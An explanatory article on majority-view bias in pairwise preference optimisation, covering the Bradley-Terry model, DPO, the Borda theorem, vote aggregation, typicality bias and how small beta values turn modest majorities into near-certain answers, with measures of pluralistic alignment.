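# Majority-view bias in pairwise preference optimisation and measures of pluralistic alignment

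## How models learn from pairs of answers, and what representing many views means

Pairwise preference optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a language model on comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. When the people marking answers disagree, the tuned model tends to give the most common view in a far larger share of its answers than the share of people who hold it, a tendency called majority-view bias. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment look for ways to make the model's answers reflect this disagreement.

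*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a survey question on how well the European Union has responded to global climate change. In the survey data, 6% of respondents chose "very good job", 56% "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job" and 8% "very bad job", while the remaining 6% did not know or refused to answer. A language model asked this question a hundred times may give different replies, because it writes by drawing from a probability distribution over possible answers. It could match the survey, with about 56 replies mildly favourable and 24 mildly critical. It could give the most common opinion, mildly favourable, every time. Or it could set out the whole range of opinions in every reply. Which behaviour is appropriate depends on what the model is for, but the training method also affects which one occurs, even if nobody chose it.

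### Example answers, preference pairs and a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and is then tuned. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the stages of tuning that became standard. They used them to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors.

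The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The resulting model could follow instructions. It then generated several answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. A pair records only which answer was preferred. If a contractor prefers a critical answer about the EU to a favourable one, the pair does not show whether one person in ten or nine in ten would have made the same choice.

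The next step turns the pairs into a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score $r(x, y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change them. Developers fit the scores by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over all the pairs.

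With only two answers, this fit preserves the size of the split. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and the 70% can be recovered from that difference. The formula is more restrictive with many answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it requires preferences to depend on score differences alone and to be broadly transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C), and that human judgements violate both conditions. The 70% could also describe either one typical person who wavers or a population in which seven people in ten are firmly on one side. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice assumes the former and treats annotators as interchangeable, so fitting one score per answer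 implicitly combines conflicting labels by a voting rule.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to humanity at large. They left for later work how the model behaves where people disagree about the right answer.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The remaining stage requires measuring how far a model has moved from where it started, mainly with two quantities from information theory.

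Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and tuning changes this to 90% and 10%. Its entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.33 bits. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different value, 0.45 bits. If the tuned model never gives B, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.74 bits, but the divergence of the old from the new is infinite, because the tuned model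 assigns zero probability to an answer that the old model gave 40% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that appear in its examples. Its average loss equals the entropy of the example answers plus the KL divergence from the examples to the model, so the loss is lowest when the model produces answers in the same proportions as the examples. If the training replies to the EU question match the survey proportions, training pushes the model towards answers that are 56% mildly favourable and 8% strongly critical. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make this argument about ordinary text prediction in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, but caution that overfitting and clues in a prompt's wording complicate it. They suggest that preference training does not have this tendency to match proportions.

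### Training the policy against a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the last stage treats the model as a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to score higher. InstructGPT went through this on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. The quantity to maximise is

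$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and β sets the price of moving away from it. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Halpern and colleagues write the formula with the inverse of β, so that their large values mean the opposite.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The divergence runs from policy to reference, however, which is the direction in which dropping a 40% answer cost only 0.74 bits.

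This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective does not require those probabilities to match the shares of people who hold each view.

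### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to skip the reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. Substituting it into the loss for fitting rewards gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for one pair:

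$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c,y_r)\big)$$

$$R(x,y_c,y_r) = \beta\,\big[s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The fraction in $s(y)$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The logarithm makes $s(y)$ positive if training has raised that probability and negative if training has lowered it. β scales the result, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the chosen answer wins.

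$R$ is the reward margin, the implied score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training raises the margins. It weights each pair's update by $\sigma(-R)$, so pairs whose rejected answer has the higher implied score get the largest weights. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at +3. With β at 0.1, a margin of only 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000.

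If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, their two pairs have margins of equal size and opposite sign, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Yao and colleagues therefore track the margins of majority and minority pairs separately. A negative margin on a minority pair means that training has shifted the odds away from the answer that group prefers.

The margin is a relative measure, so it can grow while the probabilities of both answers fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lambert (2025) describes this as a known weakness of DPO in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition November 2026), and notes that the lost probability may go to answers that appear in no training pair. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO has no separate penalty term to keep the policy near the reference during training. The derivation assumes a solution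 that includes this restraint, but a policy that has not yet reached that solution may not stay near the reference.

DPO is still in regular use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a typical part of tuning a model. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for European Portuguese that was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO over 478,000 preference pairs with β at 0.1. The DPO pass took 12 hours on 64 graphics processors. In the largest systems, preference training is now one step among many. Lambert describes recipes that add long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and some that train separate specialist models before merging their skills into one. Results about DPO alone therefore cover only part of the training that shapes these systems' answers.

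### Three ways to represent many views

A model that always gives the most common opinion represents only one view, so not all three possible answers to the opening EU question were attempts at pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the EU question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would report that many people think the Union has done fairly well and others think it has done badly, and give the reasons for each view. It would not need to say how many people hold each one. The difficulty is that someone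 has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can answer faithfully from whichever perspective it is asked to take, for example replying equally well as a critic or a supporter of EU climate policy. This suits users who want to adapt a system to their own values. But a model can follow such an instruction and still stereotype the people it is meant to portray. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic chat model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians had chosen, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% had chosen.

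*Distributional pluralism* means that, for any prompt, a model is as likely to give each answer as the population is. On the EU question, about 56 of such a model's hundred replies would be mildly favourable and eight would be strongly critical. The model would be useful for trying out a survey before paying for it, or for simulating how a group might react to a policy. The same paper by Durmus and colleagues shows how far a model can be from matching a population. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans chose. This result comes from one finished model from 2023, with no earlier version for comparison, so we can't tell from it which stage of training concentrated the answers.

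Distributional pluralism is the main standard from here on, because majority-view bias is by definition a departure from the proportions of views in a population. The standard fits questions of opinion, where the purpose is to show what a group thinks, but it is not a sensible goal for every question. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Sorensen and colleagues add that proportional answers reproduce harmful opinions at the rate people hold them, and that randomness is unwelcome in settings such as customer support.

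Representing many views also requires someone to specify the group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make this part of the definition and show why with an invented example. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that reverses the two groups still gives 50% yes overall, which matches the whole population exactly even though the model is badly wrong about both groups. A wide spread of answers does not by itself show success either, because where a population largely agrees, a faithful model has low entropy and a model that scatters its answers misrepresents people.

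## How conflicting comparisons are combined into one score

When annotators disagree, fitting one score per answer also determines how much each person's choices count, even if the developers never considered this. Under ideal conditions, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a rule from voting theory.

### The Borda theorem

In a Borda election each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival below it on every ballot. The same count works for answers to a prompt. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw the answers they ask people to compare. The Borda score of an answer is

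$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

the share of the population that prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative. If the draw happens to produce $y$ itself, that counts as a tie and contributes one half.

Suppose that every answer can take any score at all and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. The scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss then put the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising $r(y)$ a little lowers the loss as long as the model predicts fewer wins for $y$ than $y$ really gets, and lowering it helps in the opposite case. At the minimum the predicted and actual win rates must therefore agree for every answer:

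$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$. This function is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed that preferences actually followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues (2009) stated it in a form close to the one above. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought it to RLHF and credited Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results.

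Siththaranjan and colleagues added an explanation of why the formula fails in practice. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, because developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. Another is the criterion the annotator applied, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The theorem holds whatever the hidden context is, so a single score always averages over it in the same way.

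Real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions. A neural network scores every answer with one shared set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can violate even the weakest requirement of a voting rule. If the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Many datasets are also too sparse for a full ranking. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, each conversation has only two candidate replies, so the score of any third reply depends on what the model has learned from other conversations. The theorem describes the optimum of the loss function, and a trained model may be some way from it.

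### An example with three answers

In an invented example, a population ranks three possible replies to the earlier question about the European Union and climate change. Reply A is very favourable, B is mildly favourable and C is mildly critical. In this population, 55% rank A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. A is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other replies by 55% to 45%.

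The table below shows the scores when A, B and C are equally common among the candidates. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores, with A's set to zero because only differences between scores matter.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tie | 55% | 55% | 0.53 | 0 |
| B | 45% | tie | 100% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | tie | 0.32 | −0.99 |

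B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C, which outweighs its narrow loss to A. The fitted scores imply that 63% of people would choose B over A, but 45% would. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and matching the unanimous preference for B over C more closely makes the scores less accurate on the close contest between A and B.

The outcome also depends on how often C appears. If C makes up a share $c$ of the candidates, A's Borda score minus B's is

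$$0.05\,(1-c) - 0.45\,c = 0.05 - 0.5\,c,$$

whatever the balance between A and B. A therefore wins if C makes up less than 10% of the candidates, and B wins if it makes up more. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed between the two cases. The candidates usually come from a language model, as they did for InstructGPT, so the model's own habits help to decide which opinion gets the higher score.

With only two answers, the one that more than half the population prefers always has the higher Borda score, and so the higher reward. "Majority bias" is then an exact description. With three or more answers, the favoured one may be a compromise that most people would not have picked. Halpern and colleagues explain this in terms of breadth, with widely acceptable answers doing well and divisive ones doing badly. Some will see that as a virtue, but they also report the classic complaint that the Borda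 count rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

Even when a compromise reply scores highest, the resulting policy can fall short of distributional pluralism. Suppose the reference model gives the three replies equal probability and β is 1. The best policy under the fitted scores would then give A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%, although 55% of the population prefers A, 45% prefers B and nobody prefers C. A smaller β would increase B's share further.

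DPO minimises the same loss, so an ideal DPO fit orders the ratios $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ by Borda score. The final probabilities may follow a different order because they also depend on the reference model's probabilities. An answer with a high Borda score can remain rare if the reference model rarely produced it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data in which divisive answers were better on average. They numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was twice its number in half of the comparisons and zero in the other half. The average value therefore rose across the whole range, but the Borda score fell from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to between 0.45 and 0.55 above it. The fitted scores followed the Borda scores closely and dropped at 0.8.

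The Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the three-reply example, A's supporters could falsely report that they rank A over C over B. B's score would then fall from 0.65 to 0.47, and A would win with 0.53. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive, familiar from the study of elections, carries over to preference training. Although a single annotator among many could change little, a coordinated group could change more.

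### Taking a majority vote first

Developers often collect several judgements on the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately, treating the minority's labels as noise. The resulting label is the same whether 51% or 99% of the judgements favoured that choice.

With those ones and zeros, the Borda formula gives the share of head-to-head contests that an answer wins. Ranking candidates by this share is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the order is A, B, C, and the compromise reply no longer comes first. A stays first however often C appears, because an answer that wins every contest has the highest score under any mix of candidates.

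So the same population's favourite can change depending on a step that many developers would regard as cleaning the data. The favourite is B, which nobody ranks last, if the raw labels are used, but it becomes A, which 45% of people like least, if the labels are voted on first.

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A single score per answer cannot represent this cycle, and here both rules give all three answers the same score. Nash learning from human feedback needs no such score because it trains on the pairwise preferences directly.

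Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared majority voting with preserving disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Many of the answers were offensive because an uncensored model had written them. Participants rated toxicity, among other qualities, on a five-point agreement scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer. Raters differed on roughly 85% of the answers.

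The team then built five versions of the toxicity data and used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the resulting answers from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with two human experts 85% of the time. The table gives the change from the untuned models, pooled across all seven.

| How the training data treated disagreement | Change in toxicity |
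|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Kept the most frequent rating | −0.158 |
| Kept one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information that voting discards. The results support a narrower conclusion, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though, like voting, it leaves one rating per answer and hides who disagreed. Retaining how strongly the raters leaned overall seems to help. Majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater's rating, perhaps because a random tie-break decides the result when three raters choose three different points on a five-point scale. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly mostly because so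 few answers, around 250, would have passed that filter.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about the Copeland rule. The rule concerns votes on preference pairs, but the vote in the experiment was over ratings of single answers, which the team later turned into pairs. The outcome was lower toxicity, so the results do not show whether the models expressed minority opinions more often.

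### Near-duplicate answers

A language model can word one opinion in many ways, and each wording can enter the comparisons as a separate candidate. Because the Borda score averages over candidates, the number of wordings affects the result.

Suppose the candidates in the example are five wordings of A, five of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between wordings of the same reply. C makes up one candidate in eleven, or 9%, which is under the 10% threshold, so the versions of A score highest. Adding a second wording of C raises its share to two in twelve, or 17%, and the versions of B then score highest. This happens even though C is nobody's first choice and the new wording expresses no new opinion, because it is another candidate that B beats easily.

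Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and colleagues, who call a fitting procedure *robust to approximate clones* if adding a candidate very close to an existing one gives the two almost the same score and changes the other scores little. The standard Bradley–Terry fit does not have this property. Merging exact copies before training is easy, but paraphrases, reordered explanations and longer versions of the same point are harder to detect.

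Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the comparisons. They represent answers as points in a space where distance stands for difference in meaning, and give each candidate a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate. Two wordings of C then share roughly the weight that one had alone. They prove that the weighted fit is robust if preferences change smoothly across the space. But developers still have to choose the space and the measure of distance, and that choice determines how much weight each opinion gets, including whether C in the example counts for more or less than 10%.

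### What a preference pair leaves out

Pairwise comparisons leave out some information, such as how much people care, and better counting cannot recover it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance and 20% need it badly, four comparisons in five go against including it. With the nuisance counted as a loss of 1 point and the benefit as a gain of 10, including the information would gain an average of 1.2 points per user, but the fitted score would favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method working only from such comparisons can always rank the options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They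 also warn that a system that gave extra weight to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Pairs also conceal what kind of disagreement produced a split. If 60% of the labels favour A over B, at least three populations could be responsible:

- Everyone leans slightly towards A, and each person would choose it 60% of the time.
- Firm supporters of A make up 60% of the population, and firm supporters of B the other 40%.
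- Everyone prefers A, but four labels in five are random because people were tired, rushed or confused.

If each person judges one pair, all three populations produce the same data and the same fitted scores. But a model meant to reflect the population should give A about 60% of the time in the second case, and arguably every time in the other two, where A is everyone's favourite. Asking each person the same question twice would reveal the two camps, because their members always repeat their choice. In the other two populations, people would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, so asking twice would not distinguish mild preferences from careless answers.

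In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that binary comparisons cannot identify people's hidden preferences when each person supplies a limited amount of data, even if the number of people is infinite. Rankings of three or more answers can identify them, even when the rankings are incomplete.

Full rankings can reveal differences between populations that are hidden when each person makes only one comparison. In one population, half the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so they can't be distinguished from one comparison per person. Full rankings would show that nobody in the first population puts B first, while a third of the second does.

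The data needed to recover the mix of opinions depends on the assumptions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough in some models, and that asking people to pick the best of three answers is enough in others. In each case the developers must keep each person's judgements together. Some developers already collect the data they need but then discard it, as the InstructGPT team did by breaking its rankings into pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues use the extra information in a version of DPO that infers hidden groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and training a model for each group.

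### Noise and disagreement

Some conflicting labels are noise. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. Other labels may be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no view but pick something because they have to. If a comparison gave people no way to abstain, those who answered "don't know" in the European Union survey would be counted as supporting one side or the other.

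Noise and disagreement can affect the scores differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if random errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fit still ranks the answers by their average value to people, although the scores move closer together. If 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 82%, but A is still ahead. Disagreement between groups is more structured. In the three-reply example, everyone who ranks A last also ranks B first, and patterns like that can give a compromise reply the highest score.

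In real data the two are hard to separate. Ali and colleagues found some systematic differences between groups. For example, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, men and women each scored 0.38 for toxicity, and the racial and political groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44. The remaining variation could be carelessness, personal taste or different readings of the word "toxic", and with five ratings per person it is hard to tell which.

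A reward model can flag where labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a mean and a spread for each answer instead of a single score. They used HH-RLHF, in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated value when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels, and 53% with the two sets combined and the criterion hidden. The drop shows that the labels conflict, but a wide spread looks the same whether it comes from two criteria, two groups of annotators with different views, or careless labelling.

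### A shared taste for familiar text

Annotators can also agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with an answer's content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to favour conventional text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on research in psychology which found that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the reward as

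$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt, and α measures the extra credit for text that a base model, one trained only to predict text, finds probable. If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its probability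 advantage over its rival was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. Across all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, where chance would give 50%. This evidence is weaker than the HelpSteer result because the check did not hold quality constant. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 had also supplied the labels, so a human taste for the familiar could have affected those labels only indirectly. The HelpSteer result could itself have another explanation, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more conventional one may really be more helpful.

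If the bias is real, it affects the trained model even when every label is sincere and the reward model fits perfectly. Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, which makes probable answers even more probable. If the reference model gives two equally useful answers 60% and 40% of the time, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. The published estimates cannot be used directly in this formula because they are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

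Familiar wording is not the same as majority opinion, and HelpSteer did not survey opinions. But the majority view may also have the most familiar wording if a society's texts express it most often. People in the minority might then rate a fluent statement of the majority view above an awkward statement of their own, and their labels would count as support for the majority view.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove a taste that most annotators share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data, but also finds that tuned models' answers can be more varied than the human answers they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset.

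## How optimisation turns a modest majority into near-certainty

The Borda theorem predicts which answer gets the highest score. How often the trained model gives that answer depends on β and the reference model. At the values of β that developers commonly use, a view held by 60% of people can appear in more than 98% of the model's answers, even when training has estimated the 60% correctly.

### The optimum for two answers

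Suppose a question has two possible answers, a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, and the preference pairs reflect that split. Let $m$ be the reward margin of A over B. A share $p$ of the pairs then has margin $m$, the rest have margin $-m$, and the average DPO loss is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$. Raising the margin lowers the loss as long as $\sigma(m)$ is below $p$, and increases it afterwards, so the minimum is at

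$$\sigma(m) = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a 60/40 split the best margin is 0.405. The distortion appears only when the margin becomes a policy. By definition, the margin is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B since training began, where the odds are A's probability divided by B's. Solving for the new odds gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

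With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. The table shows how often the best policy gives A for three reference models when 60% of people prefer A.

| β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 94% | 98.9% |

Of the nine cells, only the one with β at 1 and an even reference matches the population. A reference model that gives A only 20% of the time can suppress the majority view, leaving A at 27% if β is 1. Lowering β to about 0.23 would bring A to the population's 60%, because the sharpening would offset the reference model's lean. But that value suits only this combination of split and reference, and a developer has to pick one β for thousands of prompts.

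The last column is the most relevant to the usual training sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first. Supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the proportions in its examples, so a reference model may already give A 60% of the time. Training on preference pairs with the same 60/40 split then raises A's share above the correct 60% at any value of β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same optimum and show that it also holds for RLHF if the reward model fits the split and the optimiser finds the best policy. In their example, with an 80/20 split and β at 0.1, the policy gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time, so the answer preferred by a fifth of the population appears about once in a million responses. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises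 the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.01 and an even reference policy, a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

The result extends to more answers if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times $s^{1/\beta}$, where $s$ is the share of people who like it best. For the survey question on the European Union and climate change, with an even reference and β at 0.5, "somewhat good job" gets 81% of the replies instead of 56%, and "somewhat bad job" gets 15% instead of 24%. With β at 0.1, "somewhat good job" gets 99.98%, and "very bad job", which 8% of respondents chose, appears about once in 280 million replies. The Bradley–Terry assumption is doubtful for answers on a scale. It implies that "somewhat bad" beats "very bad" by three to one, the ratio of their supporters, but people who think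 the Union has done well would nearly all choose the milder criticism. Without the assumption, the scores would follow the Borda order, and the exponent would magnify the gaps between them in the same way.

Sharpening does no harm when the minority labels are mistakes. If everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are careless, a policy that chooses A 99.9999% of the time is close to ideal. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, where they put rater disagreement at 37% and note that much of it may be random. In another of their examples, people barely care which of two synonyms a text uses, so they split almost evenly without anyone making an error. The best policy can still choose one word nearly every time.

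### Whether conflicting pairs cancel out

Yao and colleagues explain the majority's advantage differently. They argue that when the data contain both A over B and B over A, the two loss terms can "cancel each other out", which impairs DPO and skews it towards the majority. The two-answer calculation supports part of this argument.

The two pairs have opposite margins, but their losses are both positive and cannot cancel. At a margin of 0.405, a majority pair has a loss of 0.51 and a minority pair 0.92. Their updates, however, oppose each other. Majority pairs push the margin up with a total force of $p\,\sigma(-m)$, and minority pairs push it down with $(1-p)\,\sigma(m)$. For a 60/40 split, these forces start at 0.30 and 0.20, so the margin rises. As it rises, each majority pair gets less weight and each minority pair more, until both forces equal 0.24 at a margin of 0.405. The updates then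 cancel, and the margin stops rising.

Cancellation determines where training stops but does not produce the skew. The forces balance at the same margin whether β is 1 and the policy is perfectly proportional, or β is 0.1 and the policy gives A 98.3% of the time. They would cancel completely from the start only if preferences were evenly split, and the policy would then stay at the reference.

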